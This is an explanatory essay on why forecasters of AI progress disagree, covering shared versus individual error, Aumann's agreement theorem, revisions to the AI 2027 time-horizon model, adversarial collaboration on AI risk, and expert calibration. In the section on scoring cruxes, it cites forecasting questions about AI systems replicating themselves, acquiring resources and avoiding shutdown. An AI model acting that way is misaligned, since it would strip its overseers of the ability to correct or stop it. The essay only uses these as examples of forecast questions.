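Averaging the three forecasts also leaves the shared error unchanged. It reduces only the forecasters' own errors, which are independent and so partly cancel. The variance of their average is the own variance divided by the number of forecasters. The average forecast therefore has an error variance of 16 + 4/3, or 17.3, and a typical error of about 4.2 years, twice the spread. Adding 97 more engineers who read the same survey would reduce the typical error only to 4.0 years.

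If the survey is sound and there is no shared error, the typical error of the average is the square root of 4/3, or about 1.2 years, so the spread of 2 years overstates it. With three forecasters, the spread matches the typical error only if the shared error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 years. The forecasts provide no information about the size of the shared error.

Once the outcome is known, the same division applies to the actual errors. The average of the individual squared errors equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the forecasts around that average. For the April 2025 medians, the squared errors average 4.7 if the superhuman coder arrives in 2031 and 63 if it arrives in 2038. Disagreement contributes 4.2 in both cases, which is 90% of the total for 2031 and 7% for 2038.

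In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010), Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng built a theory of forecast uncertainty on this division and tested it against survey forecasts. In their theory, the shared error consists of shocks that hit the economy after everyone has made a forecast, such as a bank failure or a jump in the oil price. Each forecaster's own error comes from differences in information, judgement and models. A typical forecaster's uncertainty then equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variance of future shocks.

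The variance of those shocks grows with the horizon. A forecast five quarters ahead is exposed to five quarters of shocks, and if these are independent and equally large, their combined variance is five times that of one quarter's shocks. Disagreement doesn't have to grow in the same way, because no forecaster has any information about these shocks to disagree over. So the further ahead people forecast, the more of their uncertainty the spread is likely to leave out.

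The pattern appears in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of American economists. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) compares the typical forecaster's error with the error of the average forecast from 1991 to 2017. Because the panel had 90 to 100 members, their individual errors nearly cancelled in the average, and almost all the remaining error was shared. For economic growth one quarter ahead, the typical forecaster missed by 1.64 percentage points and the average forecast by 1.40. Five quarters ahead, their errors were 2.27 and 2.10 points.

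Squaring those errors separates the shared part from the disagreement part. The shared part more than doubled between the two horizons, from 2.0 to 4.4, while the disagreement part stayed at 0.7 and so fell from 27% to 14% of the total. These figures include statistical estimates for the nearly 70% of possible individual forecasts that the researchers did not have. They report that filling in the missing forecasts hardly changed the average squared errors.

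Households are a different case. Lahiri and colleagues also analysed the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. They sorted the respondents into 104 groups by age, sex and income and treated each group's average as one forecaster. Disagreement accounted for 63% of the typical group's squared error in forecasting inflation. With only 24 larger groups, it accounted for 32%, because each average covered around 58 people instead of 13 and more of the differences between people averaged out.

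The wait for a new technology is uncertain in length. Someone who expects the Automated Coder in 2035 has to allow more time for a financial crash, a chip shortage or an unexpected discovery to move the date than someone who expects it sooner. In August 2026 the authors made their forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, which excludes one such shock.

### How little two or three authors reveal

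Even the uncertainty that appears as disagreement is hard to measure in a small group. If two experts' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of five years, their dates will fall within a year of each other about one time in nine by chance, and readers will think the experts agreed.

The observed spread may differ from the true spread among all the forecasters who might have taken part. The table gives 95% intervals for the true standard deviation as multiples of the observed one, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

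| Number of forecasters | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 339 | 0.93 | 1.08 |

The April 2025 medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 have a sample standard deviation of about 2.5 years. With only three forecasters, the standard deviation across the field could be anywhere from 1.3 to about 16 years. That range is too wide to tell whether the field roughly agrees or disagrees by decades.

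The upper limits are much further from 1 than the lower ones, so the spread in a small group can understate the disagreement among experts by a larger factor than it can overstate it. The table also understates the uncertainty for co-authors, because it assumes they are a random sample of independent forecasters, and people who choose to write together tend to have similar views already. A larger panel does not remove the errors that all its members share. With 339 experts, the spread is known to within about 8%, but it still reflects only the errors that differ between them.

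### A shared error in the time-horizon model

The time-horizon model of April 2025 shows how a shared assumption can narrow the gap between forecasts. The model starts from 15-minute tasks, which AI systems could complete 80% of the time, and doubles the task length until it reaches what a superhuman coder would need. Lifland set that requirement at ten years and Jurkovic at a month and a half, about an eighty-fold difference in a central input, but their median dates were less than a year apart.

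Part of the reason is a curve to which both forecasters gave roughly 40% of their probability. On this *superexponential* curve the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If every doubling took four and a half months, Jurkovic's requirement and Lifland's would be about 28 months apart. On the superexponential curve they are about eight months apart, because the later doublings go by so quickly. (Both figures leave out any speedup from AI doing AI research.)

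In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model after working through its code. One objection was that the superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon 45 months after it begins, whatever task length it starts from. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. A reader who reran the model with a starting point of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes found that the forecast still peaked in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

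Titotal also pointed out that the original model used the same 10% figure in every run, so neither the forecasters' intervals nor the gap between them reflected any uncertainty about it. Titotal considered the case for this particular curve weak, since many other curves also rise faster than an exponential.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a curve of this kind was plausible. They argued that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon has to shoot up at some point, and that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one day to ten. They defended estimating influences for which no data exist, arguing that leaving them out would be worse. They also admitted several mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for the curve and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They at first denied that the critique would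 significantly change their overall median, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would.

They had not looked closely at titotal's section on how much AI would speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived. The speedup in their model seemed intuitively reasonable to them, but the largest problem was there.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model and compared the two versions, using Lifland's inputs. With every input at its median, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve, or September 2028 without it. The new model put it in December 2031, a delay of between three and five years. The project attributed the five-year difference to these changes:

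| Change in the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI doing AI research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from an assumption the authors had not noticed they were making. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, with no allowance for good ideas becoming harder to find. Peter Johnson's suggestions had already led Lifland to make a first correction in May. The old model also raised the speedup too quickly between the present and the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug in the code.

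Only about seven months of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected, and the project reports that better modelling moved its views more than new evidence did. The flaws were in the code and assumptions that Lifland and Jurkovic shared, so comparing their dates could not have exposed them. Outsiders found some of them by reading the model. In April, FutureSearch, which had not used the time-horizon model, had given the latest date, 2033. Including forecasters who use different methods can make part of a shared error show up as a gap between forecasts.

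Three to five years is how far the forecast was revised, though, and nobody yet knows how large the error is. Evidence from 2026 pointed back towards earlier dates. By August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had moved from mid-2032 to January 2030, although the August forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The rebuilt model may have had a shared error of its own that made its dates too late.

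The authors knew that such errors were likely and allowed for them in different ways. In April 2025 Lifland put his date later than the model's, and by December he was glad he had. He also added about a year and a half to the new model's date for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo distrusted the model too, but he left its median alone and widened the distribution in both directions, to a 9% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050. Moving the date helps only if the forecaster correctly guesses the direction of the shared error, and in 2026 the evidence went against Lifland's guess.

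## Finding out why the authors disagree

By August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had worked together for well over a year, read the same evidence and run the same model, and each knew the other's date for the Automated Coder. Their median dates were still 26 months apart. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, perfectly rational people in that position would agree. The easiest way to find out why real co-authors don't is to check which of its assumptions fails.

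### The agreement theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the theorem in 1976. Suppose two people start from the same prior, learn different things, and update by the rules of probability. If their estimates of an event's probability are *common knowledge*, the estimates must be equal. The estimates are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

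Suppose Osei and Brandt both start with a 50% chance that wet clay lies along the route of a new tunnel, and each drills one test hole. A hole comes up wet 80% of the time if there is clay and 20% of the time if there is none. Osei's hole is wet and Brandt's is dry, so Osei's estimate rises to 80% and Brandt's falls to 20%. They then tell each other only these percentages. Each can work out the other's result, because only a wet hole leads to 80% and only a dry one leads to 20%. The two results cancel, so both engineers return to 50%. If both holes had been wet, they would have agreed on 80%, and each would then have moved to 94% on hearing the other's number.

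The general proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between the two. Osei's estimate must be the same number, p, in every one of them, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the forecast event over the whole collection is therefore p. By the same reasoning, it is also Brandt's estimate, q. Under a single prior, the event has only one probability over the collection, so p equals q. The argument also works for median dates, because mixing distributions that share a median leaves that median unchanged.

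Two people can agree in Aumann's sense without having used all their evidence. Suppose the tunnel will open late if exactly one of its two digging teams switches to a new machine, because the two halves then won't meet on schedule, and on time otherwise. Osei knows what one team will do, and Brandt knows what the other will do. If each team independently has a 50% chance of switching, both engineers say there is a 50% chance of a late opening, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's forecast. They agree, but they could be certain if they pooled what they know.

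### Which assumption fails

Co-authors come close to satisfying the common knowledge condition. The AI 2027 authors print their dates side by side and discuss them in the text, so each must know what the others think. A less open group might not meet the condition. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for people to establish what each of them honestly believes.

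The theorem's assumption of consistent reasoning is a bigger problem. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast the American economy with and without assuming rapid AI progress. On some questions they excluded more than a tenth of the answers because the two forecasts and the probability of rapid progress were mutually inconsistent. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the curves the researchers fitted rather than from the economists. If Osei suspects that Brandt's numbers are inconsistent, Osei has a reason to give them less weight, and the theorem no longer applies.

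The remaining assumption is the common prior, which critics of the theorem attack most often. Suppose Brandt starts at 10% for wet clay instead of 50%, and the engineers share the results of one wet hole and one dry one. The results cancel, so Osei stays at 50% and Brandt at 10%, however long they talk. Three more wet holes would bring them closer, with Osei at 98% and Brandt at 88%. Priors matter most where evidence is scarce, and forecasters can't collect observations from the 2030s in advance.

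Priors can be hard to distinguish from information, though. If Brandt's 10% comes from twenty years of digging in the region, it is information, but Brandt can't share it like a drilling log. The economist John Harsanyi argued that all differences between rational people's probabilities should come from differences in information. Even if that is right in principle, co-authors who can't put their experience in a shared document will behave as if they had different priors.

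### Priors and information among economists

Economic forecasts offer a way to tell the two causes apart, because the same people forecast the same quantity repeatedly as the date approaches. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, used a monthly survey of private forecasters of the American economy, with an average of about 26 participants. The survey provided forecasts of growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008, made between 24 months and one month before the year's end.

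They start from the fact that growth and inflation tend to drift back towards their long-run averages. What one forecaster knows about this month's economy is useful for predicting next month but nearly useless for predicting the year after next. With values like those in their data, less than a third of a current signal remains after 24 months. If forecasters differed mainly in what they knew, they should therefore disagree mostly about the near future. Long-range disagreement has to come mostly from different beliefs about the long-run average, or from different models of how the economy returns to it.

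Forecasts differed most at long range. Growth forecasts made 24 months ahead had an average spread of 0.42 percentage points, against 0.07 one month ahead, and inflation forecasts followed much the same pattern. A year of news narrowed the spread in growth forecasts only to 0.38 points at 12 months ahead. It then shrank quickly as data for the target year came in.

The same forecasters also tended to keep their relative positions from year to year. Patton and Timmermann sorted them into thirds by how high their forecasts were. If forecasters had no lasting differences, one in the top third would have a one-in-three chance of being there again the next year. At short range, the most optimistic growth forecasters stayed in their third 63% of the time and the most pessimistic 45%. At long range, the repeat rate was above 50% for every third. During recessions, when the spread in growth forecasts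 was wider, the forecasters seemed to rely more on their priors.

The study can't separate the effect of forecasters' priors from that of their models, and its argument about long-range forecasts depends on the quantity returning to an average. AI progress doesn't obviously do that. A forecaster who knows that an unreleased system is unusually strong has learned something about the growth rate as well as the present level, and a difference in growth rate could matter more in five years than it does now. So private information could explain a long-range gap between AI forecasts, even though it couldn't explain one between inflation forecasts.

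However, private information is a poor explanation for the disagreement among the AI 2027 authors, because they publish their evidence and code. Kokotajlo's AGI medians have also stayed earlier than Lifland's over the years, which resembles the lasting optimism in the economists' survey.

### Tracing a gap to its inputs

"Different priors" is still a vague explanation. When forecasters fill in the inputs of the same model, a reader can see exactly which inputs they disagree on. The benchmarks-and-gaps model of April 2025 adds up the time needed for each step from the top of RE-Bench to a superhuman coder. The table shows the forecasters' medians for each step, in months at the 2024 rate of AI progress. FutureSearch's figures pool two of its forecasters.

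| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

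FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's. Nearly all of the difference comes from three steps: handling codebases of more than 500,000 lines (8 months), working from a vague description without tests that show whether the code is right (12 months), and allowing for obstacles that nobody has thought of (9 months). The differences on longer tasks (5 months) and on cost and speed (7 months) are in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel.

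Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for longer tasks and for cost and speed than for the other steps, which they estimated much less rigorously. For work without feedback, for instance, they looked at how much AI systems' RE-Bench scores fall when the systems can no longer make many attempts and keep the best. That is ingenious, but far from measuring how an AI system handles a vague brief inside a company. No evidence could exist for the last row, even in principle. The forecasters therefore disagreed most where they had the least evidence, as one would expect if they were relying on their priors.

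Jurkovic and Lifland differ for another reason. Jurkovic's total is ten months shorter than Lifland's, but Jurkovic was 90% sure that AI systems would reach the top of RE-Bench by November 2026, while Lifland's 90% date was January 2031.

In the time-horizon model, the task lengths that Lifland and Jurkovic required differ by a factor of eighty, and some of that difference may come from how task length is measured rather than from disagreement about AI. The notes on this input put the requirement at six months for real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives, and at ten years for METR's test tasks, extrapolated far beyond their present length and timed the way METR times them. Lifland used the ten-year figure. Converting from real work to METR's tasks multiplies the requirement by twenty, so two people who pictured nearly the same superhuman coder could have written down very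 different numbers.

### Swapping one input at a time

Comparing columns shows where the inputs differ, but not how much each difference changes the forecast date. To measure this, one can start with one forecaster's inputs, replace a single input with the other forecaster's, rerun the model and record how far the median moves, then restore the original input and repeat with the next. Each swap should include the other forecaster's whole range of values for that input, because a wide range can also move the median.

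The separate shifts usually don't add up to the gap. Take a stripped-down version of the time-horizon model with only two inputs, the task length that a superhuman coder needs and the shape of the growth curve. The curve is either steady doubling or the superexponential one, both with the April 2025 starting values. These are the waiting times in months:

| Task length needed | Steady curve | Superexponential curve |
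|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 73 | 37 |
| A month and a half | 45 | 29 |

Suppose one forecaster requires a task length of ten years and expects the steady curve, while another requires a month and a half and expects the superexponential curve. Their dates are 44 months apart. Starting from the later forecast, changing only the task length moves the date by 28 months, and changing only the curve moves it by 36. Those add up to 64 months, which is 20 more than the gap. Starting from the earlier forecast, the same two changes move the date by 8 and 16 months, which leaves almost half of the gap unexplained.

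The two inputs interact, since a longer required task adds little time when the curve is rising steeply. A fair way to divide the 44-month gap is to average each input's effect over the possible orders of the swaps. This assigns 18 months to the task length and 26 to the curve. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and a computer can calculate it for any reasonable number of inputs.

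Swapping can explain only the part of a gap that arises inside the model. Lifland's and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps medians were one year apart and their all-things-considered medians two, so about half of the final gap came from how much each of them distrusted the model. FutureSearch and Jurkovic both added a year to their model dates, so their five-year gap was already there in the model. (All of these medians are whole years, so the split is approximate.)

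### The pace of progress or its effects

People may disagree about the consequences of AI because they disagree about how capable it will become, or about what capable AI will do. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham looked at forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded that the disagreement was mainly about how capable AI will become.

Karger and colleagues tested this with a survey of economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants gave each scenario a probability, and forecast economic outcomes both overall and assuming rapid progress. The researchers then extended the usual variance split so that it separated the pace of progress from its effects. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the shares of the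 total variance were:

| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| What happens at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| How fast AI progresses | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounted for only about 16% of the variance, and nearly all of it was about effects. Disagreement about the other outcomes was also nearly all about effects. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects accounted for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about the pace of progress accounted for 0.2%.

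The economists did disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, so moving 13 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid would change the growth forecast by less than 0.2 points. Among people who expected 10% growth from rapid progress, the same disagreement would change it by about a full point. The result therefore depends on a belief that most of these economists shared, that even very capable AI would change growth only moderately.

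The scenarios also blur the split a little. Two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different AI systems, in which case some disagreement about AI was counted as disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it made little difference, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, towards faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

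The same two-stage comparison works on the AI 2027 authors. Around the start of 2026, the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians was roughly a year and a half wider for TED-AI than for the Automated Coder, because they disagreed about how long it would take to get from one to the other. Kokotajlo's medians for the two milestones were about a year apart, and Lifland's were two and a half years apart.

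### Adversarial collaboration

All these methods use numbers that forecasters have already published, whereas in *adversarial collaboration* the disagreeing parties look for the cause of their disagreement themselves. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term for an alternative to the usual exchange of hostile papers and replies. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about a common error in judging probabilities, published joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests.

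The rules vary, but a typical protocol has a neutral umpire and requires each side to describe the other's position in terms the other would accept. Before anyone collects data, both sides must also agree on which results would move each of them towards the other's view.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the best-documented use of the method on AI forecasts, a Forecasting Research Institute project from April and May 2023. The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters had disagreed widely about extinction risk and barely persuaded each other. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or a tiny economy. They were estimating a probability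 by a fixed date rather than predicting a date, but the disagreement has the same structure.

The researchers recruited eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The researchers expected the concerned participants to put it above 10%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

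Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They summarized each other's views and then looked for a *crux*, a question whose answer would bring the two of them closer together. The cruxes had to resolve by 2030, so that people could learn something long before 2100. The group came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the most promising and about an hour on each of four.

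Their views hardly moved:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Those three had changed their minds because of the news rather than the skeptics.

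### Scoring the cruxes

The researchers scored every candidate crux in two ways. *Value of information* measures how much one person would expect to learn from the answer. Write p for the person's current probability of catastrophe. If an answer would change it to q, the size of the change is:

D(q) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. The base-10 logarithm makes a change from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than a change of the same size near 20%.

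In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they can, her probability of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if they can't, it falls to 15.7%. D is 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, and the weighted average is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so this question is worth about 2% of the maximum. That was typical of the better questions for the concerned group. For each participant's own best question, the median was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

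*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people would expect their forecasts to be once they both know the answer to a question. Suppose Alice is at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. Almost all their disagreement is about whether the explosion will happen, so knowing the answer would remove 99% of it. A question has a negative score if its answer would move their forecasts further apart.

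None of the cruxes the participants found came close to that. One of the best near-term cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance by 2030, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. If it happened, the median skeptic's probability of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Several popular talking points did worse. Learning whether AI would push American growth above 4% a year by 2030 had no value to the median member of either group.

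### Why views barely moved

The 2023 project partly tested whether the two sides in the 2022 tournament disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other. This mostly wasn't the reason, since both groups could list the other side's best arguments in much the form that the other side gave them. However, the researchers judged this themselves, and a few participants complained that their opponents still misunderstood them. The concerned group also put in less than half as many hours as the skeptics.

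Judging by the scores, different expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement. But there are reasons to expect low scores even if those expectations matter. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So the skeptics could not have expected a large change from the answer to any question. The researchers also asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might move people much further than any one of them.

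Different expectations about the longer run explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned group). But the median date by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. The concerned group gave a 40% probability of disaster within the next thousand years, counting severe outcomes short of extinction, and the skeptics gave 30%.

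A gap of more than a hundredfold nearly disappeared once the question covered more time and more kinds of harm, so much of the original gap was about timing and definitions. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the emphasis on extinction misleading, because the reader largely shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction itself perhaps five times less likely. The definition doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

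The remaining disagreement seems to come from different priors. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The groups also differed in how much they trusted arguments with several theoretical steps, and no fact about AI would settle that difference. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether respected researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) would change theirs. Participants may have been deferring to their peers, or they may have reasoned that only surprising evidence could persuade people they trust.

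The selection of participants also makes the result less general than it looks. The skeptics had already been through a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments and had finished it with forecasts below 1%. Most people whom those arguments could persuade had changed their forecasts by then. Eight weeks is also a short time. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians took four years to come close together, and a great deal happened in AI during that time.

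Rosenberg, Karger and six colleagues published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the earlier report's referred to its "potential and pitfalls". Adversarial collaborations in other fields have been somewhat more successful. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

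### How the cause changes the reading of the gap

If two forecasters differ because each knows something the other doesn't, the gap should close as soon as they talk, and a reader who sees it beforehand shouldn't treat it as lasting uncertainty. But a reader can't tell from their agreement how uncertain they now are. Osei and Brandt went from 80% and 20% to a shared 50%, the most uncertain forecast of clay possible.

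A gap that comes from priors remains after discussion, which makes it more useful to a reader because it shows how much the shared evidence leaves unsettled. But its width also depends on who took part. The Forecasting Research Institute chose people because they disagreed, and got a gap of more than twenty percentage points. Changes in a gap between the same people are easier to interpret than its size at any one time. A shrinking gap suggests that evidence is starting to outweigh the priors, or that the authors have started to defer to each other.

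When the disagreement comes from an input to a shared model, it points to something that somebody could measure. Lifland and FutureSearch would have learned more from a good test of how AI systems cope with vague instructions and no feedback than from another month of argument. Inputs are also worth checking when the final dates agree. If evidence had ruled out the superexponential curve, Lifland's and Jurkovic's time-horizon medians would have moved apart, even though neither had changed their mind about what a superhuman coder needs.

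If part of the gap between the co-authors' dates comes from a reasoning error or mismatched definitions, correcting the problem should remove that part. Averaging the two dates would keep half of the mistake.

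## How far the authors' stated confidence can be trusted

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder was a little over three years wide, and Lifland's was more than forty-three. The gap between their medians can't reveal the errors they share. A forecaster who suspects the model is wrong can widen their interval to allow for those errors, but how well this works depends on how well they can judge how wrong the model might be.

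The test of stated confidence is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. The common failure is *overprecision*, which means giving intervals too narrow to contain the outcome as often as claimed. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, mention 90% intervals that contained the truth as little as half the time.

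### Counting hits and misses

Suppose Osei gives 90% intervals for the opening dates of ten roads, and three of the roads open outside them. Osei should expect one miss, but three could be bad luck. To check, one can calculate how often a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least three. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give these probabilities for 90% intervals. The AI 2027 authors give 80% intervals, which a calibrated forecaster would miss more often, so the same number of misses would be weaker evidence of overconfidence.

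| Misses out of ten | Chance if 90% intervals are well calibrated | Chance if 80% intervals are well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 7% | 32% |
| Four or more | 1% | 12% |
| Five or more | 0.2% | 3% |

Three misses are mild evidence against Osei's 90% intervals and would be almost no evidence against 80% intervals. Five misses would be hard to reconcile with either.

Ten questions will expose only large errors, though. If Osei's 80% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time, there is only about a 37% chance that Osei will miss five or more out of ten. The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent. If one contractor is building all ten roads and goes bankrupt, that one event can make all ten open late. The AI 2027 milestones are not independent either, because a delay to the Automated Coder would also delay the superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI. An author's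 intervals for all three therefore provide little more than one test.

### Scoring experts before relying on them

Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988 that analysts should test experts in this way before using their estimates. The method, which practitioners call the *classical model*, works as follows:

1. The analyst writes *target questions* about the unknown quantities that the client cares about, and *calibration questions* from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst does or will soon.
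2. Each expert answers both sets with a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers to the calibration questions fell below the expert's 5% quantile, between the 5% and 50%, between the 50% and 95%, and above the 95%. The expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from those shares. An expert whose medians are nearly always too low gets a poor score even if every answer falls inside the outer limits.
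4. The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with a flat one. An expert who says that between 5% and 10% of a population has been exposed to some hazard is more informative than one who says between 3% and 90%.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and combines the rest in proportion to their scores.

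Information scores typically vary about threefold within a study, while calibration scores vary over several orders of magnitude. An expert whose intervals repeatedly miss the true value therefore can't make up for it by giving narrow ones.

One study used the model to estimate the damage that invasive species carried by ships had done to the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered thirteen calibration questions about quantities such as the weight of the commercial fish catch in 2006, for which government agencies later published the figures. The best expert had a calibration score of 0.45 and the worst about one in a billion, and the model gave weight to only two of the nine. Weighting all nine equally produced median estimates similar to those from the weighted combination of the two, but the 90% ranges were 34% wider on average, and the calibration score was 0.044 instead of 0.93.

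Most experts do poorly on these tests. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to public health. Only 87 of the 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. Since a well-calibrated expert would fall below that line about one time in twenty, and most of the tests had only ten or so questions, it isn't a demanding standard. About a third of the experts scored below 0.0001. (The score doesn't separate narrow intervals from misplaced medians, so some of the failures may not be overprecision.)

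In six panels, experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance. A reader who trusts an interval because its author is eminent is judging the author in the same way.

Testing whether the scores help on new questions is harder, because the answers to the target questions rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, got round this by setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. They measured performance by multiplying the calibration score by the information score. The weighted combination beat an equal-weight one in 32 of the 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. It won in 26 when they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. If the two methods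 were equally good, that many wins would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries.

The weighted combinations had the advantage on the held-back questions because they were narrower. They were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their calibration was somewhat worse, which is only partly reassuring for anyone who worries that co-authors' intervals are too narrow. Other researchers who tested the model by removing one question at a time got mixed results, including no significant advantage in an analysis of forty earlier studies. Cooke argues that this procedure is biased against the weights, because removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who answered it badly.

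### Error bars in physics

Experts in elicitation studies are partly guessing. Even physicists, who have instruments and a theory of errors, report error bars that are too narrow when they measure constants. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1986 by comparing published values with later, better ones.

Their paper, *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, describes two embarrassing cases. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching oil drops. Fifteen years later physicists found that his value was off by 0.6%, or three times the stated standard deviation, because he had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same figure would have repeated the error. The other case is a quantity in particle physics that measures a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably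 well. More accurate ones since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and Henrion and Fischhoff knew of nothing in the experimental procedures that explained the difference.

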